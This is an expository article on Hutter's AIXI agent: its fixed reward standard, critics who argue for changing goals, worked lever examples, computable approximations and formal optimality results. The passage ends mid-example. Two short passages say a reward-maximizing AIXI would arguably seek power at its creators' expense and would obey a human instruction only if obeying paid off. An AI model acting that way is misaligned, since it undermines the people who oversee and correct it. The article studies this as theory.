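# AIXI's fixed reward signal, its critics, and proposals for agents whose goals change

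## Agents, rewards, utilities and goals

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. The agent starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, and its only measure of success is the total numerical reward it receives over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an ideal. In *From AGI to ASI* (artificial general intelligence to artificial superintelligence), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, treat it as the theoretical limit of machine superintelligence.

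Several researchers object to the measure of success itself. They argue that an intelligent system forms goals, drops them and finds new ones, rather than always serving one standard set at the start. Whether this objection applies to AIXI depends on what "reward" and "goal" mean, and on what it means for either to be fixed.

### The cycle of action and percept

The theory divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a single number, the reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its limbs and wheels and the data it sends over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that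 checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Rewards may be rare. In an example from Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), an agent learning chess receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. With a for an action and e for a percept, the history before cycle 4 is a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃e₃. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history the agent might meet. This makes it much larger than a plan. With two actions, two possible percepts and only three cycles, a policy must specify seven choices: one at the start, one after each possible first percept, and one after each of the four possible pairs of percepts. There are 128 ways to make these choices. Textbook reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward,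 usually assumes for simplicity that the latest percept contains everything relevant. Hutter's theory does not assume this, so the whole history may matter.

An environment gives the probability of each percept for every history and next action. AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Its world model, which gives its probabilities for what will follow each action, is a weighted mixture of all computable environments.

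In this setup, the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and acknowledges that it suits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

### Expected value, horizon and discounting

A policy and an environment together determine how probable every possible history is. To find the expected value of the policy, one adds up the rewards in each history, multiplies the sum by that history's probability, and adds the results. Usually later rewards count for less. If γₜ is the weight on rₜ, the reward of cycle t, then the value is

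V = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agent that chooses between two actions in every cycle. The cautious action brings a reward of 1. The bold action brings 2, but half the time it permanently ends the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that is always cautious collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which comes to 1. For an agent that is always bold, the chance that the interaction is still going when the reward arrives also halves each cycle, so the expected total is (2 × 1/2 × 1/2) + (2 × 1/4 × 1/4) + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which comes to 2/3. The two agents have the same expected reward in the first cycle, and the cautious agent has the higher one in every later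 cycle.

An agent's horizon is the stretch of future whose rewards it counts. Hutter's simplest version of AIXI has a finite lifetime and weights every cycle in it equally. If there is no last cycle, the unweighted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and two very different policies may both score infinity. Discounting solves this by using weights that have a finite sum.

The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a cleaning robot can start work at once and earn 0.8 per cycle, or spend 50 cycles mapping the house, earning nothing, and then earn 1 per cycle. If every cycle counts equally, mapping yields less in total after 100 cycles (50 against 80), the same after 250, and more after 1,000 (950 against 800). If each cycle's weight is instead 0.95 times the one before, the cycles after the fiftieth hold less than 8 percent of the total weight. Mapping then has a weighted average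 reward of about 0.08 per cycle, against 0.8 for starting at once. With a factor of 0.999, mapping averages about 0.95 and is the better choice. Leike measures this difference with the effective horizon, the number of cycles that hold all but a small chosen share of the remaining weight. For a share of 5 percent, it is 59 cycles at a factor of 0.95 and about 3,000 at 0.999.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that when a task has no end, there is no unique best way to trade off near and distant rewards, so whoever specifies the agent has to choose the weights, which then stay fixed. In Leike's version, the reward of cycle 1,000 has the same weight whether the agent is planning in cycle 1 or in cycle 999.

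### Reward, utility and goal

One way to score the cleaning robot is with a reward signal, a number that arrives with each percept. For example, a dirt sensor on the robot's underside could send 1 whenever it reads the floor beneath as clean and 0 otherwise. The agent's only aim is to make the sum of these numbers large.

A utility function assigns a value to a whole history, or to a state of the world, whether or not any reward arrives. For example, the robot's utility might be proportional to the area of floor that is clean at the end of the day. The sum of the rewards in a history is also a utility function. Wyeth and Hutter replace this sum in the formula for expected value with other functions of the history, which gives a wider family of agents that includes AIXI. A function of the history can still only use what reached the robot, such as its camera images, and the room may differ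 from those images.

In the everyday sense, a goal is an outcome to bring about, and it may be given as an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen before six". A goal specifies less than a utility function because it separates success from failure without ranking the failures. The kitchen instruction, for example, does not settle whether a half-clean kitchen at six is better than a spotless one at seven. Hutter treats achieving a goal as a special case of maximizing reward, in which the agent receives a single reward at the end, once it has achieved the goal. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) hold that talk of reward already presupposes a goal, because the environment does not really give rewards, but has states that are more or less favourable relative to the agent's goals.

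These scores can easily differ. If a rug slides over a stain, the sensor reads clean and the robot keeps receiving reward, but the room is no cleaner and the robot has not followed its instruction. If the owner mops the floor, the robot gets full marks for both the sensor reading and the state of the room, but it did nothing to follow its instruction.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a well-chosen reward signal can express any goal, because everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that the known results on when preferences can be represented by such a sum typically assume that the latest percept contains all relevant information. AIXI's environments do not satisfy this assumption, so the proposal remains a hypothesis for AIXI.

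### What "fixed" can mean

People who call AIXI's goal fixed may mean quite different things. They may mean that its task is fixed, with the same activity always earning the reward, but AIXI does not require this. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the agent does not know the reward function in advance, and that function may be any computable one, including one that varies over time. For example, the robot may earn its reward by cleaning on weekdays and keeping still on Sundays, and it has to learn this for itself.

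They may instead mean a fixed reward rule, an unchanging link between events and rewards. Suppose that in March the owner disconnects the dirt sensor and from then on awards points by hand for clean windows. The rule has changed, but AIXI still covers this environment if some program could generate the rewards, including the change in March. A defender might fairly reply that, logically, there was always one rule, with the date as an input. But this stretches "unchanging rule" to cover all rewards except those with no computable pattern, not even a probabilistic one.

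AIXI requires a rule for scoring histories that stays the same throughout the agent's life, whichever tasks score well. In every cycle the agent tries to maximize the same total reward. A cleaning robot may switch from floors to windows, but nothing in its experience can lead it to give rewards received in March double weight, or to value clean windows apart from the reward they bring.

Much of the disagreement over AIXI comes from confusing its standard of success, which is fixed, with its task, which depends on what the environment rewards. Critics point out that intelligent beings change their goals and that AIXI cannot. Defenders answer that AIXI will pursue whatever its environment comes to reward. Both are right, because the critics are talking about the standard and the defenders about the task. AIXI's behaviour can therefore be flexible even though its standard is fixed, but that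 flexibility doesn't explain where the standard came from.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls instrumental goals steppingstones towards an overall destination. The cleaning robot recharges because a flat battery would stop the cleaning. Recharging would have a different status for a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain that Hutter imagines. Its reward combines its own "well-being", measured for instance by its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. Charging would therefore add to its total reward directly, even if the robot did nothing useful afterwards.

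AIXI has one final goal, which is to maximize its total reward. Everything else it pursues, such as winning a chess game or cleaning a floor, is instrumental, and these instrumental goals change constantly as the agent learns what brings reward. Some of them could be dangerous. Wyeth and Hutter write that the drive to maximize reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, even at the expense of its creators and whatever rewards they administer, and they give this as a reason to study agents whose final goals a designer can specify.

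AIXI also has many changing goals, so a list of changing goals is not evidence against it. A critic has to show that an intelligent agent's final goals change, or that the distinction between final and instrumental goals does not hold for such an agent.

### The parties

Hutter and his co-authors understand intelligence as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments, with performance measured by reward. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS, argues that a system should manage many goals at once. The abstract describes these goals as restricting one another and changing over time. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes the goals imposed on a system from those the system derives from them, and Wang and Hammer (2015) set out four assumptions behind AIXI and similar models of decision-making. Weinbaum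 and Veitas doubt that an agent already equipped with goals is the right place to begin. For them, intelligence starts with forming the problem, which a definition based on a given goal leaves out. Goertzel, by contrast, accepts that a system has top-level goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he expects advanced systems to rewrite even these and looks for ways to govern the pace. Heylighen denies that living things maximize a single utility function. He thinks they choose through many partly independent mechanisms, and that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world.

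## How AIXI chooses an action

An agent in an unknown world has to predict what each action would lead to and then choose one. Before AIXI, prediction and choice had separate mathematical theories. Sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best action for an agent that already knows the probability of every outcome, as a backgammon player knows the odds of the dice. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction makes predictions when the probabilities are unknown, but it assumes that the predictor cannot influence what happens, as in weather forecasting. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combined the two by replacing the true probabilities in decision theory, written μ, with probabilities of Solomonoff's kind, written ξ. The name AIXI joins "AI" with "xi", the name of the Greek letter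 ξ.

### Weighting programs by their length

Suppose a sequence begins 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever would produce it, and so would a program that prints "01" five times and then only ones. The next symbol is 0 under the first program and 1 under the second. Solomonoff's method keeps both, along with every other program that fits, but it gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The second program needs extra bits to specify where the pattern stops, so its prediction counts for less. The weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which is 1/8 for a program of 3 bits.

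Solomonoff later proved that these predictions approach the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities. According to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the expected squared errors, added up over an infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

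A program's length depends on the programming language. Because a translator lets a program written in one language run in another, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same output in two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Theorists usually ignore this constant, though Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter in practice.

### The formula

To turn prediction into a theory of action, Hutter's candidate programs read actions as well as print percepts. A candidate environment q receives a₁ and outputs e₁, receives a₂ and outputs e₂, and so on. The universal prior gives each such program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length. The weight of a whole series of percepts, given the actions, is then

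ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives a₁…aₘ.

AIXI learns only by eliminating programs. A program drops out of the sum permanently as soon as it outputs a percept that differs from the one the agent received. The surviving programs keep their relative weights, and dividing these weights by their new total gives probabilities. Random environments need no special treatment because, as Hutter pointed out in 2012, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, each with a different sequence of random outcomes fixed in its program.

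In cycle k, with the history so far given and m as the last cycle that counts, AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} max{aₖ₊₁} Σ{eₖ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The curly brackets show what each operation ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the sum by the weight of the programs that predict that future. It then works backwards from the last cycle. In each cycle, it adds up the results over all the percepts the environment might send, which amounts to averaging, and then keeps only the action with the highest result.

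The two operations alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. If the formula averaged over all percepts first and maximized afterwards, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions and could not react to anything it learned.

Reward enters the formula in two places. It is part of each percept, so the candidate programs have to predict it, and those that predict it wrongly drop out. This is how AIXI learns what brings reward. Reward also appears in the sum rₖ + … + rₘ, the only place where the formula treats one future as better than another. The candidate programs supply the rewards in this sum, but no program can change the rule that AIXI adds them up and prefers the larger total.

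Without this sum, nothing would distinguish the agent from its environment. Hutter models both as machines that read each other's output, and their roles are symmetrical until he designates part of the agent's input as reward. He explains that people will eventually be the environment, and that they want to tell the agent what is good and wrong rather than have the agent tell them.

### A worked example

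Suppose an agent has two levers, L and R, and perceives only its reward. Only two programs, Dud and Jackpot, are consistent with its history so far. Under both, L always gives a reward of 0.5, while R gives 0 under Dud and 1 under Jackpot. Real environments would need much longer programs, and infinitely many would fit the history, but the calculation would have the same form.

| Program | Length | Weight | Weight after normalization | L pays | R pays |
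|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Jackpot | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With two cycles left, pulling L twice gives a certain reward of 1.0. If the agent pulls R first, it expects 0.2 from that pull and learns which program is true. It then pulls R again for another 1 if R gave a reward (probability 0.2), or switches to L for 0.5 if R gave nothing (probability 0.8). The expected total is 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so AIXI pulls L.

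With five cycles left, pulling L every time brings a total of 2.5. Pulling R first brings an expected 0.2 from that pull, and the remaining four cycles bring 4 in total if Jackpot is true or 2 if Dud is true. The expected total is 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so AIXI pulls R. With four cycles left, the two options have the same expected total.

AIXI pulls R even though it considers it four times as likely that R gives no reward. Most of the time it will end up with 2.0 instead of 2.5, but this loss is small compared with the gain if R does give a reward. The gain depends entirely on the agent being able to choose its later actions after seeing the result of the first. If it had to fix all five actions in advance, the best list beginning with R would have an expected total of only 2.2, and pulling L every time would be better.

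Designers of learning agents usually have to set how much an agent explores, for example by making it act at random now and then or by adding a bonus for novelty. AIXI needs neither, because its calculation already includes the value of information. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain. An agent with a novelty bonus might watch a screen of random static forever, whereas AIXI would watch it only if that helped to predict rewards. Hutter wrote in 2000 that with a long enough horizon or a general enough prior, most if not all problems of balancing exploration against using existing knowledge disappear.

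The example also shows how AIXI can remain ignorant. If the agent has only three cycles left, it pulls L every time. L gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, so pulling it rules out neither, and the agent never learns what R does. Hutter's proof that ξ approaches the true probabilities covers only the actions the agent takes, so it does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent has never tried. This limit weakens the claims that AIXI is optimal.

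### When the payoffs change

A third program, Swap, is 6 bits long. For two cycles it behaves exactly like Jackpot. From cycle 3 onwards the levers' rewards are switched, so L gives 1 and R gives 0.5. With Swap included, the normalized weights of Dud, Jackpot and Swap are about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. At the start of a five-cycle run, R is still the better first pull, with an expected total reward of 2.77 against 2.64 for starting with L.

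Suppose that Swap is the true environment. In cycle 1 the agent pulls R and receives 1, which eliminates Dud. Jackpot and Swap remain, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both predict that R will pay 1 again in cycle 2, and it does. In cycle 3 either lever would reveal which program is true, so only the immediate reward matters. The expected reward is 0.83 for R and 0.67 for L, so the agent pulls R. It receives 0.5, which eliminates Jackpot, so it pulls L in the last two cycles and receives 1 each time.

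The agent has switched from R to L, but it still judges actions by the same standard. Swap was among its hypotheses from the beginning, and the change in cycle 3 was a fact about the environment that it had not yet learned.

The same is true of instructions. If a person tells AIXI in cycle 3 to stop caring about reward, AIXI receives the sentence as an observation. This may rule out some programs, such as those in which nobody speaks, and it may be good evidence about what the person will reward next. But AIXI will obey only if it expects obeying to bring more reward.

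### The choice of horizon

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A short horizon makes AIXI neglect distant rewards, like the cleaning robot that never maps the house, and an infinite horizon without discounting can be even worse.

In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for k consecutive days can then take k² days of holiday. It receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. If its life lasts 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. A longer life justifies a longer period of work. If its life never ends, another day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and never receives any reward. The infinite horizon causes this failure, which occurs even if the agent knows the rules perfectly.

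Hutter considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people who are k years old seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He prefers to weight the reward of cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. This keeps the total weighted reward finite and lets the agent look further ahead than any computable schedule would allow.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

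The formula defines AIXI's action, but no algorithm can compute it exactly. A candidate program that has reproduced the history so far may run for a day without printing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print it or run forever. A computer could run all the candidate programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it delivers its output. The total would rise towards the correct value, but nobody could tell how much was missing, and a program that finished late might change which action ranked best. Hutter describes an algorithm that outputs one action after another and eventually settles on the right one, but never indicates that it has done so.

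Katayama (2019) lists two more obstacles in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. First, the sum has infinitely many terms because there are infinitely many candidate programs. Second, the values are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so if two actions have exactly the same value, a computer that compares them digit by digit will never finish.

AIXI's optimality therefore concerns how much experience an agent needs, regardless of computing time. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted by RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a large number. An agent that sees the message and the public key already has all the information it needs, because the key determines the factors. AIXI can therefore decrypt the message easily, although a real computer could take impossibly long to find the factors.

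### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version is called AIXItl, where t limits the computing time per cycle and l limits the length of a program. His first idea was to keep the AIXI formula but admit only candidate environments within these limits. The resulting agent would outperform other agents that plan by exhaustive search, but this is a weak result, since a chess program that searches exhaustively in a reasonable time plays badly.

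AIXItl searches through policies. In each cycle, every candidate policy outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will achieve, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. An inflated estimate could get a poor policy chosen, so AIXItl admits only policies that come with a proof that their estimates are never too high.

1. Before the first cycle, go through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. Keep the policies that they show to be free of exaggeration.
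2. Discard policies longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining policy for at most t steps. A policy that has not finished by then receives a rating of 0.
4. Perform the action with the highest rating, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

AIXItl's rating is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes computing time of order t × 2^l, because there are about 2^l policies to run. With l at only 100 bits and t at a thousandth of a second, one cycle would take around 40 billion billion years. The search for proofs takes additional time, of order n² × 2^n if the proofs can have up to n bits, and n has to be much larger than l.

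AIXItl may also overlook a policy that acts well but cannot show in time that its actions are good. It may switch between policies in every cycle, so each has to continue what others began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game in the middle. He concedes in the 2000 paper that AIXItl seems only to move the problem of AI to a different level, but he thinks reducing the problem to questions of computation is valuable.

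### Other approximations

Katayama removes the limit on length. He writes the candidate environments in a language in which every program finishes, so the agent never waits for one that runs forever. Such languages cannot express every computable environment, but they can express everything that a machine with a fixed time limit can do. Katayama proves that a computer can then calculate the value of each action to any precision. Exact ties would still be a problem, so he avoids them by adding random digits far down in the prior weights. He proves only that the calculation is computable and does not offer a fast algorithm.

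Practical versions give up much more. In 2012 Hutter described a program called MC-AIXI-CTW, by Joel Veness and colleagues, as the most powerful approximation so far. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a prediction method from data compression. It samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, using a search technique that had succeeded in computer Go. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules or given any other knowledge specific to each game. These are small environments, and the program still maximized the sum of rewards, so the results do not show whether that sum is the right standard.

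### AIQI

AIXI and its approximations keep a model of the environment and use it to plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) introduced an agent that does neither, called AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in a given situation. Like AIXI, AIQI uses a weighted mixture of hypotheses that it updates with experience, but its hypotheses predict only the total discounted reward that will follow an action, not the events that produce it. In the lever example, AIXI works out the value of R from the events that Dud and Jackpot predict. AIQI would estimate directly how much reward tends to follow a pull of R after a history like the present one.

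An action's total reward is available only after the counting period ends. If AIQI counts rewards over ten cycles, the total for its action in cycle 100 is available only after cycle 109. Some of the ten most recent actions would therefore lack totals, and a predictor that needs the total for every past action could not work. Kim and Lee solve this by recording totals only at regular intervals at least as long as the counting period. They use a separate predictor for each possible starting point, so that one is ready in every cycle.

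AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted total reward, but at a fixed rate it picks an action at random to explore. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any margin chosen in advance of the best possible policy's. AIXI, which never acts at random, lacks this guarantee. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. This assumption is demanding because those rewards depend on how AIQI will act, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee show that such hypotheses exist if the agent can consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

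AIQI also depends more than AIXI on who produced its experience. If someone else chose the actions in its history, AIQI learns how much reward followed each action given that person's later choices. An action that an expert could follow up well may look worthless in a beginner's history. AIXI can use the same history to learn how the environment works and then plan better actions.

AIQI has no world model, no planning and no built-in estimate of the value of information, but it still aims at a discounted sum of rewards with fixed weights. This similarity to AIXI matters more to the dispute over goals than the differences do, because it means the fixed standard is not a by-product of the way AIXI models the world.

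### AIXI as an upper bound

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026, uses AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the universal prior. AIXI maximizes this average, so no agent can score higher.

Genewein and colleagues place human-level artificial general intelligence lower on the scale, and define it as roughly the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is well above that. They suggest that it should, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. One way to study such systems is to extrapolate from present ones, but this may mislead if superintelligence turns out to be very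 different. Another is to start from AIXI, an upper limit that computable agents can approach as they improve, though simple methods of approaching it need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains.

The limit applies only to the average across environments, so an agent built for chess will beat AIXI at chess while AIXI is still learning the rules. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but say that AIXI must eventually win as the set becomes broader. They add that a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data, because AIXI begins with no experience, while a trained language model has already processed a large part of the internet.

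They also think current AI systems resemble AIXI. Training a model to predict huge amounts of text is a form of compression, and in principle the model could approach Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Adding planning and decision-making would then follow AIXI's design. They say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main influence on modern AI.

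It follows from the definition of the score that AIXI is an upper bound on reward-seeking ability, but it is less clear that it is an upper bound on intelligence in general. An agent could work out the lever machine perfectly and still always pull the lever that gives less reward, because it is interested in the sound the lever makes. Its score would be low however well it understood the machine, because the score measures skill only in agents that want the reward.

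## Why the theory needs a fixed standard of success

A policy is optimal if no other policy ranks above it, so optimality requires a way to rank policies. In a single known environment, policies are ranked by expected value. But AIXI does not know its environment, and a policy that does well in one may do badly in another. Hutter and his co-authors have proposed several ways to judge whether a policy is optimal from its values across environments, all based on the same value function.

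### The Legg–Hutter measure

The Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI maximizes, comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg and Hutter. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. To avoid choosing discount weights, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment then determines the trade-off between near and distant rewards.

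One of these environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and no reward otherwise. A learner that only records how much reward tends to follow each action cannot discover this pattern, so it scores lower than one that also remembers its last two actions. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight in the sum.

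The formula has no separate term for the goal, because the rewards in each environment define success there. Legg and Hutter compare the agent to an animal in training, which always wants treats but has to learn which trick earns them.

The choice of weights matters a great deal and needs its own justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, on an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

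### Pareto optimality and self-optimization

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The lever machine with five cycles left illustrates this. The last column weights Dud at 0.8 and Jackpot at 0.2.

| Policy | Total under Dud | Total under Jackpot | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull L | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
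| Pull R once, then choose the better lever | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Pull R twice, then choose the better lever | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The third policy is not Pareto optimal, because the second does as well under Jackpot and better under Dud. Neither of the first two beats the other in both environments.

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that the policy with the highest weighted average is Pareto optimal. If a rival did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average would be higher, because every environment has a positive weight. This would contradict the assumption that the original policy has the highest average. AIXI is the policy with the highest weighted average over all computable environments, so the proof applies to it. Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced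 Pareto optimality, which means that a rival's weighted gains over AIXI in some environments can never exceed its weighted losses in others. In the table, switching from the second policy to the first gains 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under Dud and loses 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 under Jackpot.

These properties compare AIXI with equally ignorant agents, but self-optimization is a higher standard. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, as its lifetime grows, its average reward per cycle in every environment in the class approaches that of the best policy designed with full knowledge of that environment.

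No policy can achieve this for all computable environments. Suppose that in one environment, pressing a red button in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing a blue button brings 0 forever, while in another the buttons are reversed. The agent must make an irreversible choice with no evidence to base it on.

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the policy with the highest weighted average reward over that class is too. This holds because its weighted shortfall can be no larger than the other policy's. If that shortfall is Δ and the true environment has weight w, the shortfall in the true environment is at most Δ/w. A small weight increases this bound by a constant factor, but a long enough lifetime offsets that factor.

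His main example is a class of environments in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of what follows, and the agent can always get back to any situation. Because it can recover from any mistake, the agent can explore at random for a while and then use what it has learned. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it might explore for about 10,000. A lifetime a thousand times longer reduces the upper limit on its shortfall per cycle to a tenth. If the agent discounts future rewards, its horizon has to keep growing as it ages. With a constant discount factor the horizon never grows, so a long period of exploration is never worthwhile.

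### When the standard changes midway

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot judges its year by the number of floors cleaned, and in July decides that only clean windows matter. The change is in the standard itself, and no reward signal is involved. Two policies, A and B, would produce these results:

| Policy | Floors, January–June | Windows, January–June | Floors, July–December | Windows, July–December |
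|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Policy A is better for the whole year by the January standard, with 14 floors against 7. Policy B is better by the July standard, with 9 windows against 2. The owner could instead judge each half-year by the standard in force at the time. A then wins by 12 to 11 if a window counts as much as one floor, but B wins by 16 to 14 if a window counts as much as two. The two standards and the date of the change therefore do not determine which policy is better.

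A further rule would settle the question, for example "count floors until the end of June, then count windows double". But this rule scores the whole year and does not change during it, so it is a fixed standard. Hutter's proofs also need a fixed standard, because they compare the value of AIXI's policy with that of a rival, and no conclusion follows from the comparison if the meaning of "value" changes partway through.

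This argument shows only that whoever ranks the policies needs a fixed rule. A theorist could use a fixed standard to score an agent whose goals change, even if the agent does not share that standard. AIXI is a special case because it maximizes the same quantity that the theorist uses to judge it. Whether an agent with changing goals would undo its own plans, or pay to trade in circles, is a separate question.

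### Whether one number is enough

Sutton proposed that any fixed standard of success can be expressed as a sum of rewards, even if it is first stated in another form. This is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. They begin with four axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which they illustrate with fruit and chocolate:

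- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
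- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a toss for the apple or the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a utility function represents them, where the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

This utility is easy to turn into rewards if rewards may depend on the whole history. The reward in each cycle is the change in utility. If the utility goes from 0 to 3, then to 2 and then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms are therefore enough for rewards of this kind. But working out such a reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

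Textbook reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one cycle of experience, A and B two possible continuations, and u the utility. The axiom amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. What happens first may reduce the difference between two continuations, but it can never reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal can be expressed through Markov rewards exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. In their theorem, the discount may depend on what the agent experiences. They cite earlier work by Silviu Pitis, who argued that a constant discount factor cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

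The theorem gives conditions under which rewards can represent one set of preferences. An agent might satisfy all the axioms in March and again in April, with different preferences each month, and the theorem would then give it two reward functions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent's goals must stay the same.

### A task that needs memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a simple task that breaks the fifth axiom. An agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move can make these four policies better than all others.

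A smaller task shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms. It can sweep or mop, and it has to do a different job in each room. Suppose sweeping and mopping earn s₁ and m₁ in the first room and s₂ and m₂ in the second. Both acceptable policies should earn the highest possible total, which we can call T:

s₁ + m₂ = T and m₁ + s₂ = T.

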